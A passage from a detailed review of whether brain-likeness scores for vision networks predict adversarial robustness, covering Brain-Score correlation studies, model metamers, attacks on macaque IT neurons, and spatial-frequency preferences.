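where α is the eigenspectrum exponent. According to the theory, if α is below 1, tiny changes in an image can cause unbounded changes in the responses. Kong and colleagues found exponents of about 1 in macaque V1, as Stringer and colleagues had in mice. Adversarial training raised the exponents of both networks in the matched pairs, although they stayed well below 1.

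If training a network for some goal gives it V1-like features, that is only weak evidence that V1 evolved to serve that goal. Vision scientists have already explained many properties of early vision by other goals, such as representing images with few active neurons or predicting what comes next. The layerwise networks add another possible explanation. Kong and colleagues themselves mention one based on development. Infants see poorly at first because the retina is immature, and networks trained on blurred faces learn filters for coarser patterns. V1's preference for moderately coarse patterns might therefore reflect what infants see rather than a need for robustness.

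Animals don't face computed attacks; for them, a small perturbation would be something like dim light or noise in the retina. If V1's properties protect against these ordinary disturbances, a network that acquires those properties should handle them better. Yet when Yerxa and colleagues tested AlexNet on distorted images, the adversarially trained version classified 39.1% correctly, compared with 43.4% for the standard one. This is only modest evidence against the normative explanation, because the test images include sketches and silhouettes as well as noisy photographs, and nobody claims that V1 evolved to handle sketches or silhouettes.

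A simpler explanation is that adversarial training happens to remove fine detail. Few V1 neurons prefer very fine patterns, so a network that represents less fine detail would give the linear map fewer irrelevant features, and its predictions would improve. The levelling-off at an L2 limit of 0.5 fits this explanation well, because further robustness wouldn't help once training had suppressed the detail that interferes with the predictions. But the same pattern would appear if V1 needed to be robust only to very small disturbances, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

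The two explanations are also partly compatible, since ignoring fine detail could be what makes V1 robust. They differ on whether V1 ignores fine detail because this makes vision robust or for some unrelated reason. Tests on artificial networks can show that robustness and ignoring fine detail go together, but not why V1 evolved or developed this way.

Kong and colleagues propose that V1-likeness could also influence robustness, so that training networks to have V1-like eigenspectra, or to prefer coarser patterns, could make them more robust. They cite an experiment by Nassar and colleagues, in which penalising networks whose eigenspectrum exponents differed from 1 improved adversarial robustness on a small set of handwritten digits. The matched pairs can't test this proposal, because they vary robustness training rather than V1-likeness directly.

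## The case that brain-likeness scores are weak predictors

The correlations between V1 scores and robustness come from pools of 30 and 40 convolutional networks, and many of the same designs appear in both. Blaine Hoak, Kunyang Li and Patrick McDaniel of the University of Wisconsin-Madison examined whether the relationship holds for vision models in general. If it did, developers might be able to make models more secure by making them see more as people do. They released a preprint in February 2025 and the final version as a workshop paper in January 2026. They concluded that average brain-likeness is at best a weak indicator of robustness, but called some individual benchmarks "strong predictors".

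If the correlation is weak across a broad pool of models, someone choosing from a large public collection learns little about a model's robustness from its brain score. That wouldn't mean the 2020 correlation was a mistake.

### From 434 models to 144

Brain-Score had results for 434 models, 240 of which were available in its public registry. Hoak and colleagues removed 89 of these because they didn't fit ImageNet's 1,000 categories or because gradient masking prevented a proper attack. They were left with 144 models after also removing all seven networks with Dapello and colleagues' simulated V1, which AutoAttack couldn't handle either.

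Most of the 144 models are CNNs, but some are vision transformers or hybrids of the two. Some learned their features without category labels, some were trained adversarially, and some were trained to favour shape over texture. The researchers attacked them all with AutoAttack on ImageNet photographs, at L-infinity limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

They then compared robust accuracy with 105 Brain-Score benchmarks, averaging the neural, behavioural and engineering benchmarks separately because the overall Brain-Score can hide differences in neural similarity. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) found that the behavioural average explained 95% of the variance in the overall score, while the neural average explained 33%. The two models with the best overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on neural scores.

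### What the averages predict

The table gives the share of variance in robust accuracy that each average explained (R²), with p-values in brackets.

| Average score | Attack at 0.25/255 | Attack at 0.5/255 | Attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.094 (0.0008) | 0.040 (0.03) | 0.029 (0.07) |
| Behavioural | 0.057 (0.009) | 0.002 (0.66) | 0.000 (0.88) |
| Engineering | 0.194 (below 0.0001) | 0.074 (0.003) | 0.023 (0.10) |

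At the usual 0.05 threshold, the neural and engineering averages correlate significantly with robust accuracy under the two weaker attacks, and the behavioural average only under the weakest. None of the three correlates significantly under the strongest attack, 1/255. Even the neural average's highest correlation, an r of about 0.31, is almost no help in predicting a model's robust accuracy.

The engineering average predicted robust accuracy better than either measure of biological similarity at the two weaker attacks. This is probably because engineering benchmarks include accuracy on ImageNet and on distorted photographs, and a network that classifies few unaltered images correctly can't have high robust accuracy. Unlike Dapello and colleagues in one of their checks, Hoak and colleagues didn't divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy, so all nine results still reflect differences in clean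 accuracy. Brain scores might predict the share of correct answers that survive an attack better than they predict robust accuracy.

All three correlations weaken as the attack gets stronger, partly because of a floor effect as standard networks drop towards chance. But adversarially trained networks stand out most under these stronger attacks, and in the 2020 results they kept the V1 correlation high when the attacks became four times as large. The neural average evidently separates them from the other models much less well than the V1 score did.

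The reported p-values don't quite match a pool of 144 models. With 144, an R² of 0.029 would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. The reported 0.07 corresponds to about 115 models, and the p-values for the engineering averages correspond to about 120. Some models may have lacked the necessary scores, or some of the analysis may date from an earlier version of the study with a smaller pool. The correlations are weak in either case, but whether the one for the neural average at 1/255 is significant depends on how many models the fit included.

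### Benchmarks that point in different directions

An average can conceal a useful benchmark among many useless ones, so Hoak and colleagues also computed each benchmark's rank correlation with robust accuracy.

Among the neural benchmarks, those for V4 and IT had the strongest positive correlations at small and medium attack sizes. At 1/255, the strongest positive correlation came from a V2 benchmark that measures how well a linear map from the model predicts V2 responses to synthetic textures and matched noise. The most negative correlations typically came from benchmarks based on functional MRI, which measures human brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. These benchmarks use representational similarity rather than a fitted linear map, so the difference could come from the species, the recording method or the scoring method.

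Behavioural benchmarks often correlated positively with robustness under the weakest attack and negatively under the stronger ones. Adversarially trained networks could explain this reversal. They are the most robust models at 1/255 but are often less accurate on ordinary and distorted photographs, so their mistakes may be less like people's.

The behavioural tests that stood out most use silhouettes with a disrupted shape. People find these hard to recognise, but many networks do surprisingly well, apparently because they rely less on the arrangement of an object's parts. Models whose accuracy fell on these images, as people's did, tended to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues inferred that the ability to recognise objects without their overall structure makes networks less robust. Their correlations can't establish this, since a third property could affect both that ability and robustness.

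Among the engineering benchmarks, most correlations with robustness were positive at the weakest attack and shrank as attacks got stronger. Tests of shape bias kept their correlation best. These tests show a model an image with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, and measure how often it identifies the object by shape. But shape bias doesn't measure similarity to neural responses, so this result isn't evidence that neural scores predict robustness.

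Hoak and colleagues interpret the V2 result as a sign that robust models process texture more as primates do, but the benchmark can't separate texture processing from early vision in general. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that adversarial training improves V2 predictions mainly for neurons that behave like V1 neurons, so a robust network could score well on the V2 benchmark without processing texture in a V2-like way.

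### How strong the "strong predictors" are

The paper shows the individual correlations as colours on a heat map, without printing their values. The colour scale runs from -0.4 to 0.4, so unless the researchers cut it off below the largest values, no benchmark correlates with robustness more strongly than 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variance in the rankings. If a linear correlation had that size, predictions based on it would still have a typical error 92% as large as guessing the average. The "strong" correlations are therefore strong compared with those of the other benchmarks, but too weak to give useful predictions.

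Testing so many benchmarks makes the leading ones harder to trust. Correlating 105 benchmarks with robustness at three attack sizes gives 315 correlations. Even if none reflected a real relationship, about 16 would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, on average. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A correlation would then have to reach about 0.31 in a pool of 144 models, or about 0.34 in a pool of 115. Correlations close to 0.4 would still pass, but a correlation of 0.2 would fall well short.

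The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here, because many benchmarks overlap and the three attack sizes give similar rankings. But the correlations that pass it are probably still somewhat inflated, since the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Ahlert and colleagues applied the correction when they compared benchmarks with one another, while Hoak and colleagues report no correction for the heat map. The best check would be to choose the leading benchmarks on one set of models and test them on model families outside that set.

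The paper's code is public, but its documentation lists no correlation values. Users who follow it download the latest Brain-Score results, which change over time, so a new run could give different numbers from the paper's.

Hoak and colleagues also argue for the importance of specific kinds of alignment using a two-dimensional map of all the models. They made the map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep models with similar benchmark profiles close together. The models with high robust accuracy at the weakest attack formed a tight cluster, while the fragile ones were mostly scattered. The researchers concluded that robust models occupy a particular region of "alignment space".

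This suggests that a combination of benchmarks might predict robustness better than any average, but it doesn't show that alignment is responsible for the robustness. The benchmark profiles include engineering scores, so the robust cluster could be mostly models with high ordinary accuracy. Models from one family also tend to have similar profiles and similar robustness, which would produce clusters even if neither property affected the other.

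### What changed between versions

The first preprint covered 118 models and highlighted texture benchmarks from both V1 and V2. Its average scores explained up to 13% of the variance in robust accuracy. In the final version, neural averages explain at most 9% and behavioural averages at most 6%, and only the V2 benchmark leads the neural category at the strongest attack.

Average scores were weak predictors of robustness in both pools of models. An R² of 0.13 corresponds to an r of 0.36, and chance could easily produce the difference between that and 0.31 with samples of this size. The list of leading benchmarks changed more, even though the two pools must share many models, which is a reason for caution about using any particular benchmark as a guide to robustness. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), which tests whether brain-like vision-language models resist misleading text, still cites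 the 118-model version as finding that more human-aligned models tend to be more robust.

### Why the result differs from the one in 2020

Dapello and colleagues found in 2020 that V1 scores correlated with robustness at r = 0.85, while the later study found r = 0.31 for the neural average across 115 models. Both studies used the same L-infinity limit, 1/1020 (0.25/255). The difference in correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.71 to 0.93 for the 2020 result and about 0.13 to 0.46 for the later one. Models from the same family aren't independent, so both intervals should be wider, but the gap between them is large.

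Averaging could account for a great deal. The neural class contains 37 benchmarks, and only one of them uses a linear map to V1 recordings like the one behind the 2020 score. Suppose that an average gives k benchmarks equal weight, that their scores vary equally, and that they correlate with each other at r̄ on average. If benchmark i correlates with robustness at rᵢ, the average correlates with it at

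$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,\bar{r}}}$$

Ahlert and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.198 among 69 Brain-Score metrics across 80 models. With that value for r̄, if one V1 benchmark correlated with robustness at 0.85 and 36 other benchmarks were unrelated to it, the average of all 37 would correlate with robustness at only about 0.05. If all 37 correlated with robustness at 0.2, their average would reach 0.43, because averaging strengthens weak signals that agree.

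Model rankings also depend on how scores are averaged. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its raw scores, the new ordering correlated at only 0.47 with the original Brain-Score ordering. They warned that such choices could greatly affect studies that correlate brain-likeness with other quantities.

However, averaging can't be the whole explanation. The heat map also shows the V1 benchmark separately, and this benchmark uses the same recordings as the 2020 score. If the colour scale covers all the values, its correlation with robustness is at most 0.4 in the new pool. The switch from linear to rank correlations probably explains little of that drop. If the 27 standard networks of 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.7, adding three networks that score highest on both measures would raise it to about 0.78.

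Noisy brain scores are another possible cause. Kubilius and colleagues found that models' scores for predicting IT neurons correlated at 0.87 across datasets when new monkeys saw the same images, but only at 0.57 when the images were very different. If 0.57 were the reliability of a brain score, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.85 to about 0.64. That drop is substantial, but far too small to explain a correlation of 0.31.

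The more varied pool of models is the most likely reason for much of the remaining gap. An intermediate version of the study lists 114 models by name, and they differ from the 2020 pool in several ways.

- There are large transformers and ConvNeXts, a newer kind of convolutional network, that learned from image-text pairs before training on ImageNet.
- Some networks trained on only a small part of ImageNet, so they have low clean accuracy and almost no room for robust accuracy. They may still have reasonable V1 scores, since learning to recognise objects does little to improve the match to V1.
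- Nine entries are versions of one network, ReAlnet, and add much less information than nine separate designs would.
- About seven names indicate adversarial or other robustness training, or roughly 6% of the list, compared with 10% in 2020. Five more mark AdvProp, which uses adversarial images mainly to improve ordinary accuracy.

The smaller share of robust networks doesn't matter much by itself. If, as before, all the other networks are equally fragile and the robust ones have V1 scores three standard deviations higher, the correlation would be 0.67 with 10% robust networks and 0.58 with 6%. The other differences probably matter more, because they add models in which robustness and V1 similarity can vary for unrelated reasons.

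In 2019, Kubilius and colleagues found that the correlation between Brain-Score and ImageNet accuracy depended on the range of models. They compared well-known networks and small AlexNet-like ones saved at different stages of training, using the version of Brain-Score available at the time. Brain-Score and accuracy correlated at 0.90 among models with less than 70% accuracy, but there was no significant correlation above 70%. PNASNet ranked only 13th on Brain-Score, although its 82.9% accuracy was among the highest at the time.

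Better object recognition went with greater brain-likeness among weaker models but not in the next generation, so a study of only the weaker models would have been wrong about later ones. V1 scores and robustness may follow the same pattern, with a relationship that holds among older CNNs and flattens out elsewhere. But Kubilius and colleagues suspected that the earlier break might come from training settings used by some of the most accurate networks, such as label smoothing, rather than from high accuracy itself. That break also concerns accuracy, not robustness, so it shows only that such a break can happen.

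The stronger attack is a less convincing explanation. AutoAttack improves on PGD most when a defence has distorted a network's gradients, and the gradients of standard networks are usually informative. At 0.25/255 the loss also rises almost linearly as the image changes, so PGD should find most of the perturbations that AutoAttack finds. Another difference is that Dapello and colleagues averaged robust accuracy over L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, while Hoak and colleagues used L-infinity alone. A V1 score might predict resistance to the combination better than resistance to one kind of attack.

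Removing the networks with a simulated V1 can't explain the gap, because Dapello and colleagues also left theirs out of the correlation. Hoak and colleagues don't say how many of the other 89 models they dropped because of gradient masking. If many of those had high brain scores and some real robustness, removing them could have weakened the correlation, but nothing in the paper suggests this.

A simple analysis of the 144-model pool, which contains many CNNs of the kinds tested in 2020, could settle much of this. It would correlate scores on the V1 regression benchmark with robust accuracy under AutoAttack in those CNNs alone. If the correlation were again near 0.7, the V1 relationship would be real but limited to one kind of network. Otherwise, the earlier result would look much more doubtful.

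### Tests from 2026

Large comparisons from 2026 mostly addressed other questions about brain-likeness, but some are relevant to whether it predicts adversarial robustness. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) points out that models that differ in many respects often reach similar brain-alignment scores. If the scores barely separate the models, we can't expect them to predict a property on which the models differ widely.

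Robust networks can still do well on a brain score, as the matched pairs showed for V1. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) introduces a measure of how fully a model recovers the responses of a brain region. It compares ResNet-50s trained with category labels, without labels, on image-text pairs and for L2 robustness, and the robust one scored highest. This is another sign that robustness training affects brain scores, but because the comparison includes only one robust network, it provides little evidence about whether the scores predict robustness across models.

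In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked at behaviour instead of neural responses. Using four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two CNNs and two transformers, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures on which two classifiers disagreed. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two categories for 1,008 images, with ten judgements per image.

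On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, each of four classifiers agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted the same responses with 85% to 87% accuracy. The figures near 50% are less poor than they look, because the two classifiers always favoured opposite categories. Anyone who agreed with one disagreed with the other, so the four classifiers had to average about 50%. One classifier could still have matched people's choices much more often than the rest, but none did. The classifiers' robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%, so a difference of 20 percentage points in robustness came with almost no difference in agreement.

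For a fairer measure, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, none of which they had used to create the images. These models agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Even the leading robust models therefore categorise ambiguous images quite differently from people. Because all 17 are highly robust by current standards, the result can't show how human-likeness varies between fragile and robust models.

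## The case that predicting neural responses misses what matters for robustness

Neural predictivity measures how well a network predicts the differences in neurons' responses to very different pictures, such as a face and a harbour. Robustness depends on how a network's own responses change when a single picture changes by an amount too small to notice. Two networks could therefore predict neurons equally well and behave very differently under attack, which would help to explain the weak correlations between predictivity and robustness in large pools of models.

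A made-up example shows how far apart the two properties can be. Let r(x) be a neuron's response to image x, with a standard deviation of σ across photographs, and suppose a model predicts

$$p(x) = r(x) + b\,(u \cdot x)$$

where u is a direction in pixel space, such as a very fine pattern, along which photographs hardly vary. If u·x has a standard deviation of 0.05 across photographs and is unrelated to r, and b is 2σ, the extra term adds a typical error of only 0.1σ. The model's predictions then correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.995. But a perturbation of L2 size 5 along u changes the extra term by 10σ, which is far more than the difference between almost any two photographs.

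Whether this happens depends partly on whether the linear map from a network layer to neural responses keeps or filters out such fragile features.

### Similar predictions, different sensitivity

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, found that models fitted to predict brain responses remain fragile. They used functional MRI scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection in which four people each viewed 1,000 shared photographs three times. They studied three regions of high-level visual cortex, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. For each region, they fitted a ridge regression from a network's best layer to the scans for 485 photographs, then tested it on the other 515.

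They did this with 14 standard networks, including older CNNs, vision transformers and models trained on image-text pairs, and with ResNet-50s adversarially trained at L2 limits from 0.1 to 5. The standard networks predicted the scans almost equally well. When the researchers divided each score by the highest one, the variance across models was 0.001, a standard deviation of about 3% of the top score.

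The researchers then attacked the fitted models by searching for the small image change that most altered the predicted brain response. Their main L2 limit on the change was 5, or about three brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Pilot tests suggested people couldn't detect changes of this size. In one example, such a change to a photograph of a face pushed the predicted response of the face region well outside its normal range, while shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. All the standard models were highly sensitive even at a limit of 1, although some, such as the image-text model BLIP2, were more stable. The adversarially trained networks were much more stable than the standard models but had similar prediction scores.

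McNeal and Ratan Murty tested whether a perturbation designed for one model affected the others. Perturbations designed for standard models barely affected other models, while those designed for adversarially trained models transferred somewhat better, especially to other adversarially trained models. But the adversarially trained networks shared one architecture and differed only in the strength of their training, so some overlap was likely whether or not they resembled the brain. The near-zero similarity between the standard models' most sensitive directions is also less striking than it seems, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values are almost always nearly perpendicular.

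In a further test, the perturbations were enlarged until each model predicted the same change in response. Adversarially trained models needed much larger perturbations, but these now transferred well to other models and altered the image in recognisable ways. Perturbations aimed at the face region made an image look more like a face or less like one, and those aimed at the scene region turned people into background. Noise of equal size didn't transfer as well, so size alone can't explain the transfer.

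These perturbations fit what neuroscientists know about the three regions, but nobody in the study viewed the altered images in a scanner. The title's claim that the sensitive directions are "brain-like" therefore depends on agreement between models and on the regions' known preferences. McNeal and Ratan Murty list the lack of new recordings as a limitation. In a November 2025 talk on the work, McNeal (2025) sketched the brain's true sensitivity as a curve marked "We don't know yet!" The study shows that models have large differences in sensitivity that predictivity scores don't capture, but without the brain's curve it can't show which model has the right amount.

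### Tests with new recordings

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) made new recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques. They fitted a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to the recording sites, using responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

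They then used each network to alter ten photographs in graded steps, so that a site's response should rise or fall by a predicted amount, and showed the altered photographs to the monkey the next day. In the first monkey, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses averaged 0.855 for the adversarially trained network's images and 0.470 for the standard network's. In the second, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. The researchers also made images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. For these images, only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

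This is good evidence that two networks can predict neural responses to ordinary photographs equally well while one is a better guide to how neurons respond to targeted changes. The evidence comes from one pair of networks and five sites in each monkey, and the image changes weren't limited to ones too small to see. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a later abstract from the same group, reports from a wider evaluation that predicting neurons' responses well doesn't guarantee control of them.

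In a more extreme case from hearing research, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared a standard speech-recognition network with an adversarially trained version. Both predicted brain scans of people hearing natural sounds about equally well, and their predictions were so highly correlated that those sounds could not have distinguished the networks. The researchers then synthesised sounds that made the networks' predictions as uncorrelated as possible. In six new listeners, the adversarially trained network predicted responses to these sounds well, while the standard network's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

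The comparison probably favours the robust network. A standard network's predictions are easy to change, so the quickest way to make the two networks' predictions differ is often to exploit the standard one's weaknesses. This makes a large gap more likely, though it doesn't make the result wrong, since a good model of the brain shouldn't have those weaknesses. The synthetic sounds also differ greatly from natural ones, so they test how far the predictions generalise, not how they change when a particular sound is altered slightly. The same distinction applies to *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, which compares 70 ImageNet networks but measures robustness on unusual images instead of adversarial attacks.

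### Images that a model treats as equal

A network can also differ from people by ignoring changes that matter to them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used model metamers, which are images that produce almost the same responses in a chosen layer as a natural photograph. To make one, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels until the layer's responses matched those to the photograph. They kept an image only if the match was far better than chance and the network assigned it the same category as the photograph.

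People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If a network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognise its metamers as easily as the original photographs. They recognised metamers from early layers well, but accuracy fell close to chance for the last layers of standard networks, and many of those images looked like noise. Four of the first five networks tested ranked among the top 11 on a neural prediction benchmark at the time, so a high rank didn't prevent this failure.

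In every visual network tested, adversarial training made metamers significantly more recognisable to people. Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect, and forcing a standard network's metamers to be smooth helped less than adversarial training did. People still recognised late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained networks less easily than natural photographs.

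The recognisability of a network's metamers didn't closely track its Brain-Score predictivity. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues compared scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT with the recognisability of metamers from the layer that best predicted each area. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none of the four was significant after correction for multiple tests. For IT, a correlation of up to about 0.92 was possible given the measurement noise. The networks had fairly similar brain scores, which limits how well those scores could predict anything that varied widely between them.

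However, metamers are only indirect evidence about robustness. An unrecognisable metamer shows that a network can treat images as the same when they look different to a person. Adversarial vulnerability is the reverse fault, in which a change that a person doesn't notice alters the network's response, and a network can have either fault without the other. Among the 26 networks, robustness and metamer recognisability correlated at 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

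One modified AlexNet had a simulated V1 at its front end, like the networks of Dapello and colleagues, and another blurred its internal responses before reducing their resolution. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the second network's metamers much more easily. The metamer results therefore support the claim that brain scores miss important differences between networks and people, but they don't show that those differences determine robustness.

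### Attacking neurons directly

All these comparisons assume that the brain is stable under small perturbations. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* by attacking sites in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Because they couldn't compute gradients through real neurons, they designed the attacks using a model of the neurons, which they improved over six days.

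1. They connected an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 21 output units, one for each recorded site.
2. For each site, they used PGD on the model to find image changes that should raise or lower the response most.
3. They showed the original and altered images to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each and counted spikes.
4. They retrained the model on the recordings and attacked it again the next day with new images.

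The attacks had L2 sizes from 1 to 10. At the smallest size, the change they produced in the real neurons was 2.7 times as large on the sixth day as on the second.

To compare neurons with artificial units, Guo and colleagues divided the average change in response by the response's normal variation:

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \left| r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta) \right|\right]$$

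Here rᵢ is the response of site or unit i, and σᵢ is its standard deviation across unaltered images. The network units are from the layer just before the final classifier. Units in a standard ResNet-50 shifted by more than ten times their normal variation, and IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as those units. But two networks adversarially trained at an L2 limit of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

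The comparison probably understates the sensitivity of IT neurons, because the researchers could attack the networks with full knowledge of their gradients but had to use an imperfect model to attack the neurons. The recordings appear to come from a single monkey, but all 21 sites were sensitive, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual sites.

Small perturbations could reverse a site's preferences. Guo and colleagues took images from the category a site responded to least and perturbed them to increase its response. On average, a perturbation of about size 4 was enough to match the site's response to its preferred category. At size 10, the sites fired at 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred images. The perturbed images usually still didn't look like anything from the preferred category.

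### How perception could be stable when neurons aren't

These results are puzzling because people barely notice the smallest of these perturbations. Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two images shown in succession were identical, and the participants detected perturbations of size 1 with 51% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

Human perception may be less stable than people assume. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked people to sort perturbed photographs into nine categories. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect on their choices. With perturbations of L2 size 30 from an adversarially trained version, about 90% of responses no longer named the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The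 effect was similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

However, these perturbations were much larger than those that shifted single neurons. The table shows how much each pixel value would change if a perturbation of each size were spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image.

| L2 size | Brightness levels per value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.1 | Attacks in the early V1 correlation studies |
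| 1 | 0.7 | Smallest attack on IT sites |
| 5 | 3.3 | Main attack on models fitted to brain scans |
| 10 | 6.6 | Largest attack on IT sites |
| 30 | 20 | Disruption of about 90% of human category choices |

A perturbation of size 30 is large enough to add visible features of another object. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that above a size of about 20, an attacker can fool people without any model of vision, just by pasting in an object. The perturbations in the 2023 experiment were far more efficient than that, since mixing in a random image of the target category had no effect. Perturbations also had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted an adversarially trained network. The experiment shows that human perception has weaknesses too, but not that it fails at the perturbation sizes that disturb IT neurons.

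Population readout is another possible answer, because the brain presumably judges an object's category from many neurons together. Suppose that n neurons each respond more strongly to dogs than to cats, by an average of d, and that later areas add up their responses. The sum then differs between the categories by nd. Suppose also that a perturbation of size ε can shift any one neuron by εg, but that each neuron is sensitive to a completely different pattern of pixel changes. The best attack on the sum can then shift it by only εg√n, so compared with the difference between the categories, the shift is

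$$\frac{\varepsilon g \sqrt{n}}{n d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon g}{d}$$

With 100 neurons, the sum would be ten times as stable as a single neuron. But if all the neurons were sensitive to the same pattern, their shifts would add up and the advantage would disappear.

Recordings from IT suggest that the truth lies between these extremes. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used subtle image changes to raise the activity of one IT site while barely affecting six others, so the sites can't all be sensitive to the same image changes. But they could push groups of about ten sites towards chosen patterns of activity. In tests on three monkeys, the intended shift averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the size of the unintended change. Some patterns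 were much harder to induce than others, and a readout that relied on the harder ones would be more stable than a typical neuron. The experiments didn't test whether the image changes affected what the monkeys saw.

But population readout can't be the full explanation, because artificial networks also combine many units in their final layer, and standard ones are still easy to fool. For people to be more stable than an adversarially trained network with similarly sensitive units, the brain would have to combine its neurons' responses better or correct errors later.

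Noise could also hide small shifts in a neuron's response, because later areas can't reliably detect a shift much smaller than the neuron's ordinary variation between presentations of the same image. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that in networks with noisy responses, the representations of clean and perturbed inputs overlap. The same noise can also make ordinary inputs harder to classify. Noise could plausibly hide the effects of the smallest attacks on IT, but not of attacks that make neurons fire faster than they do for the images that normally excite them most.

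The paradox depends partly on how researchers normalise sensitivity. Guo and colleagues divided it by the variation in responses across images. An artificial unit that is nearly silent for most images has a small standard deviation, so even a moderate response to a perturbed image counts as a large shift. Dividing by the difference between categories, or by the variation across repeated presentations, could change how neurons compare with artificial units. Neither choice would remove the reversal of the sites' preferences, which doesn't depend on normalisation.

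### What a more informative score would measure

A brain-likeness score that says something about robustness would have to include responses to slightly altered versions of the same image. It would compare how much the model and the brain respond to each alteration, and which alterations affect them most. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) offers one way to do this with human perception. If J is the matrix of derivatives of a model's responses with respect to the pixels, and each response has independent noise with standard deviation τ, a small change δ should be detectable in proportion to

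$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\delta^{\top} J^{\top} J\, \delta}$$

The method finds the changes that the model predicts will be most and least visible, so researchers can check these predictions against what people see. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) develops this approach for comparing a set of models around the same image.

A score based on neural recordings would need a target level of sensitivity. It would penalize a standard ResNet-50 for being about ten times as sensitive as IT, but also a network much less sensitive than IT. If the IT measurements are right, such a score might separate standard networks from adversarially trained ones but couldn't reward further gains in the stability of individual units. It would also need to cover the readout, since attacks on a classifier succeed by changing the evidence for a category, not the response of one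 unit. Decision variable correlation compares category evidence between models and brains, but it would need perturbed images to show how that evidence changes under attack.

A brain-likeness score that includes the size of a model's response to small perturbations risks being circular. This quantity can be measured without brain data and is already highly informative about robustness, so the score would probably predict robust accuracy even if its neural part added nothing. A useful test would compare networks with equal overall sensitivity and check whether those sensitive to the same image changes as real neurons are more robust. The recordings that come closest to such a test compare one standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained version, so they can't separate the effect of matching neurons from the effect of overall sensitivity.

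## Whether a preference for coarse image detail explains both properties

A network that ignores very fine patterns gives an attacker fewer ways to change its answer unnoticed. It also resembles macaque V1 more closely, because few neurons there prefer such patterns. Robustness and V1 predictivity could rise together because both depend on how much fine detail a network uses, even if neither affects the other. If so, robust networks and V1-like networks should both prefer coarser patterns, and making an ordinary network rely more on coarse detail should improve both its robustness and its V1 score.

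### Measuring the detail a network prefers

Any image is a sum of striped patterns with different orientations and spatial frequencies, and a Fourier transform computes how strong each pattern is. Low frequencies carry the layout and large shapes, while high frequencies carry fine texture and the exact position of edges. For networks, researchers often measure frequency in cycles per image instead of cycles per degree of visual angle. A standard image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across its width, because each cycle needs a light pixel and a dark one.

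Kong and colleagues scored networks by how closely their units' preferred frequencies matched those of V1 neurons, with 1 as a perfect match. They showed each network Gabor patches, striped patterns that fade towards the edges, in ten orientations, ten phases and ten frequencies from 2.5 to 56 cycles per image. They took one unit per filter from the layer that best predicted V1 and averaged each unit's responses over orientation and phase to find its preferred frequency. They then drew 150 units at random, as if recording from 150 neurons, and compared their preferences with those of 101 real V1 cells, repeating the draw 1,000 times for each network.

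| Architecture | Standard training | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
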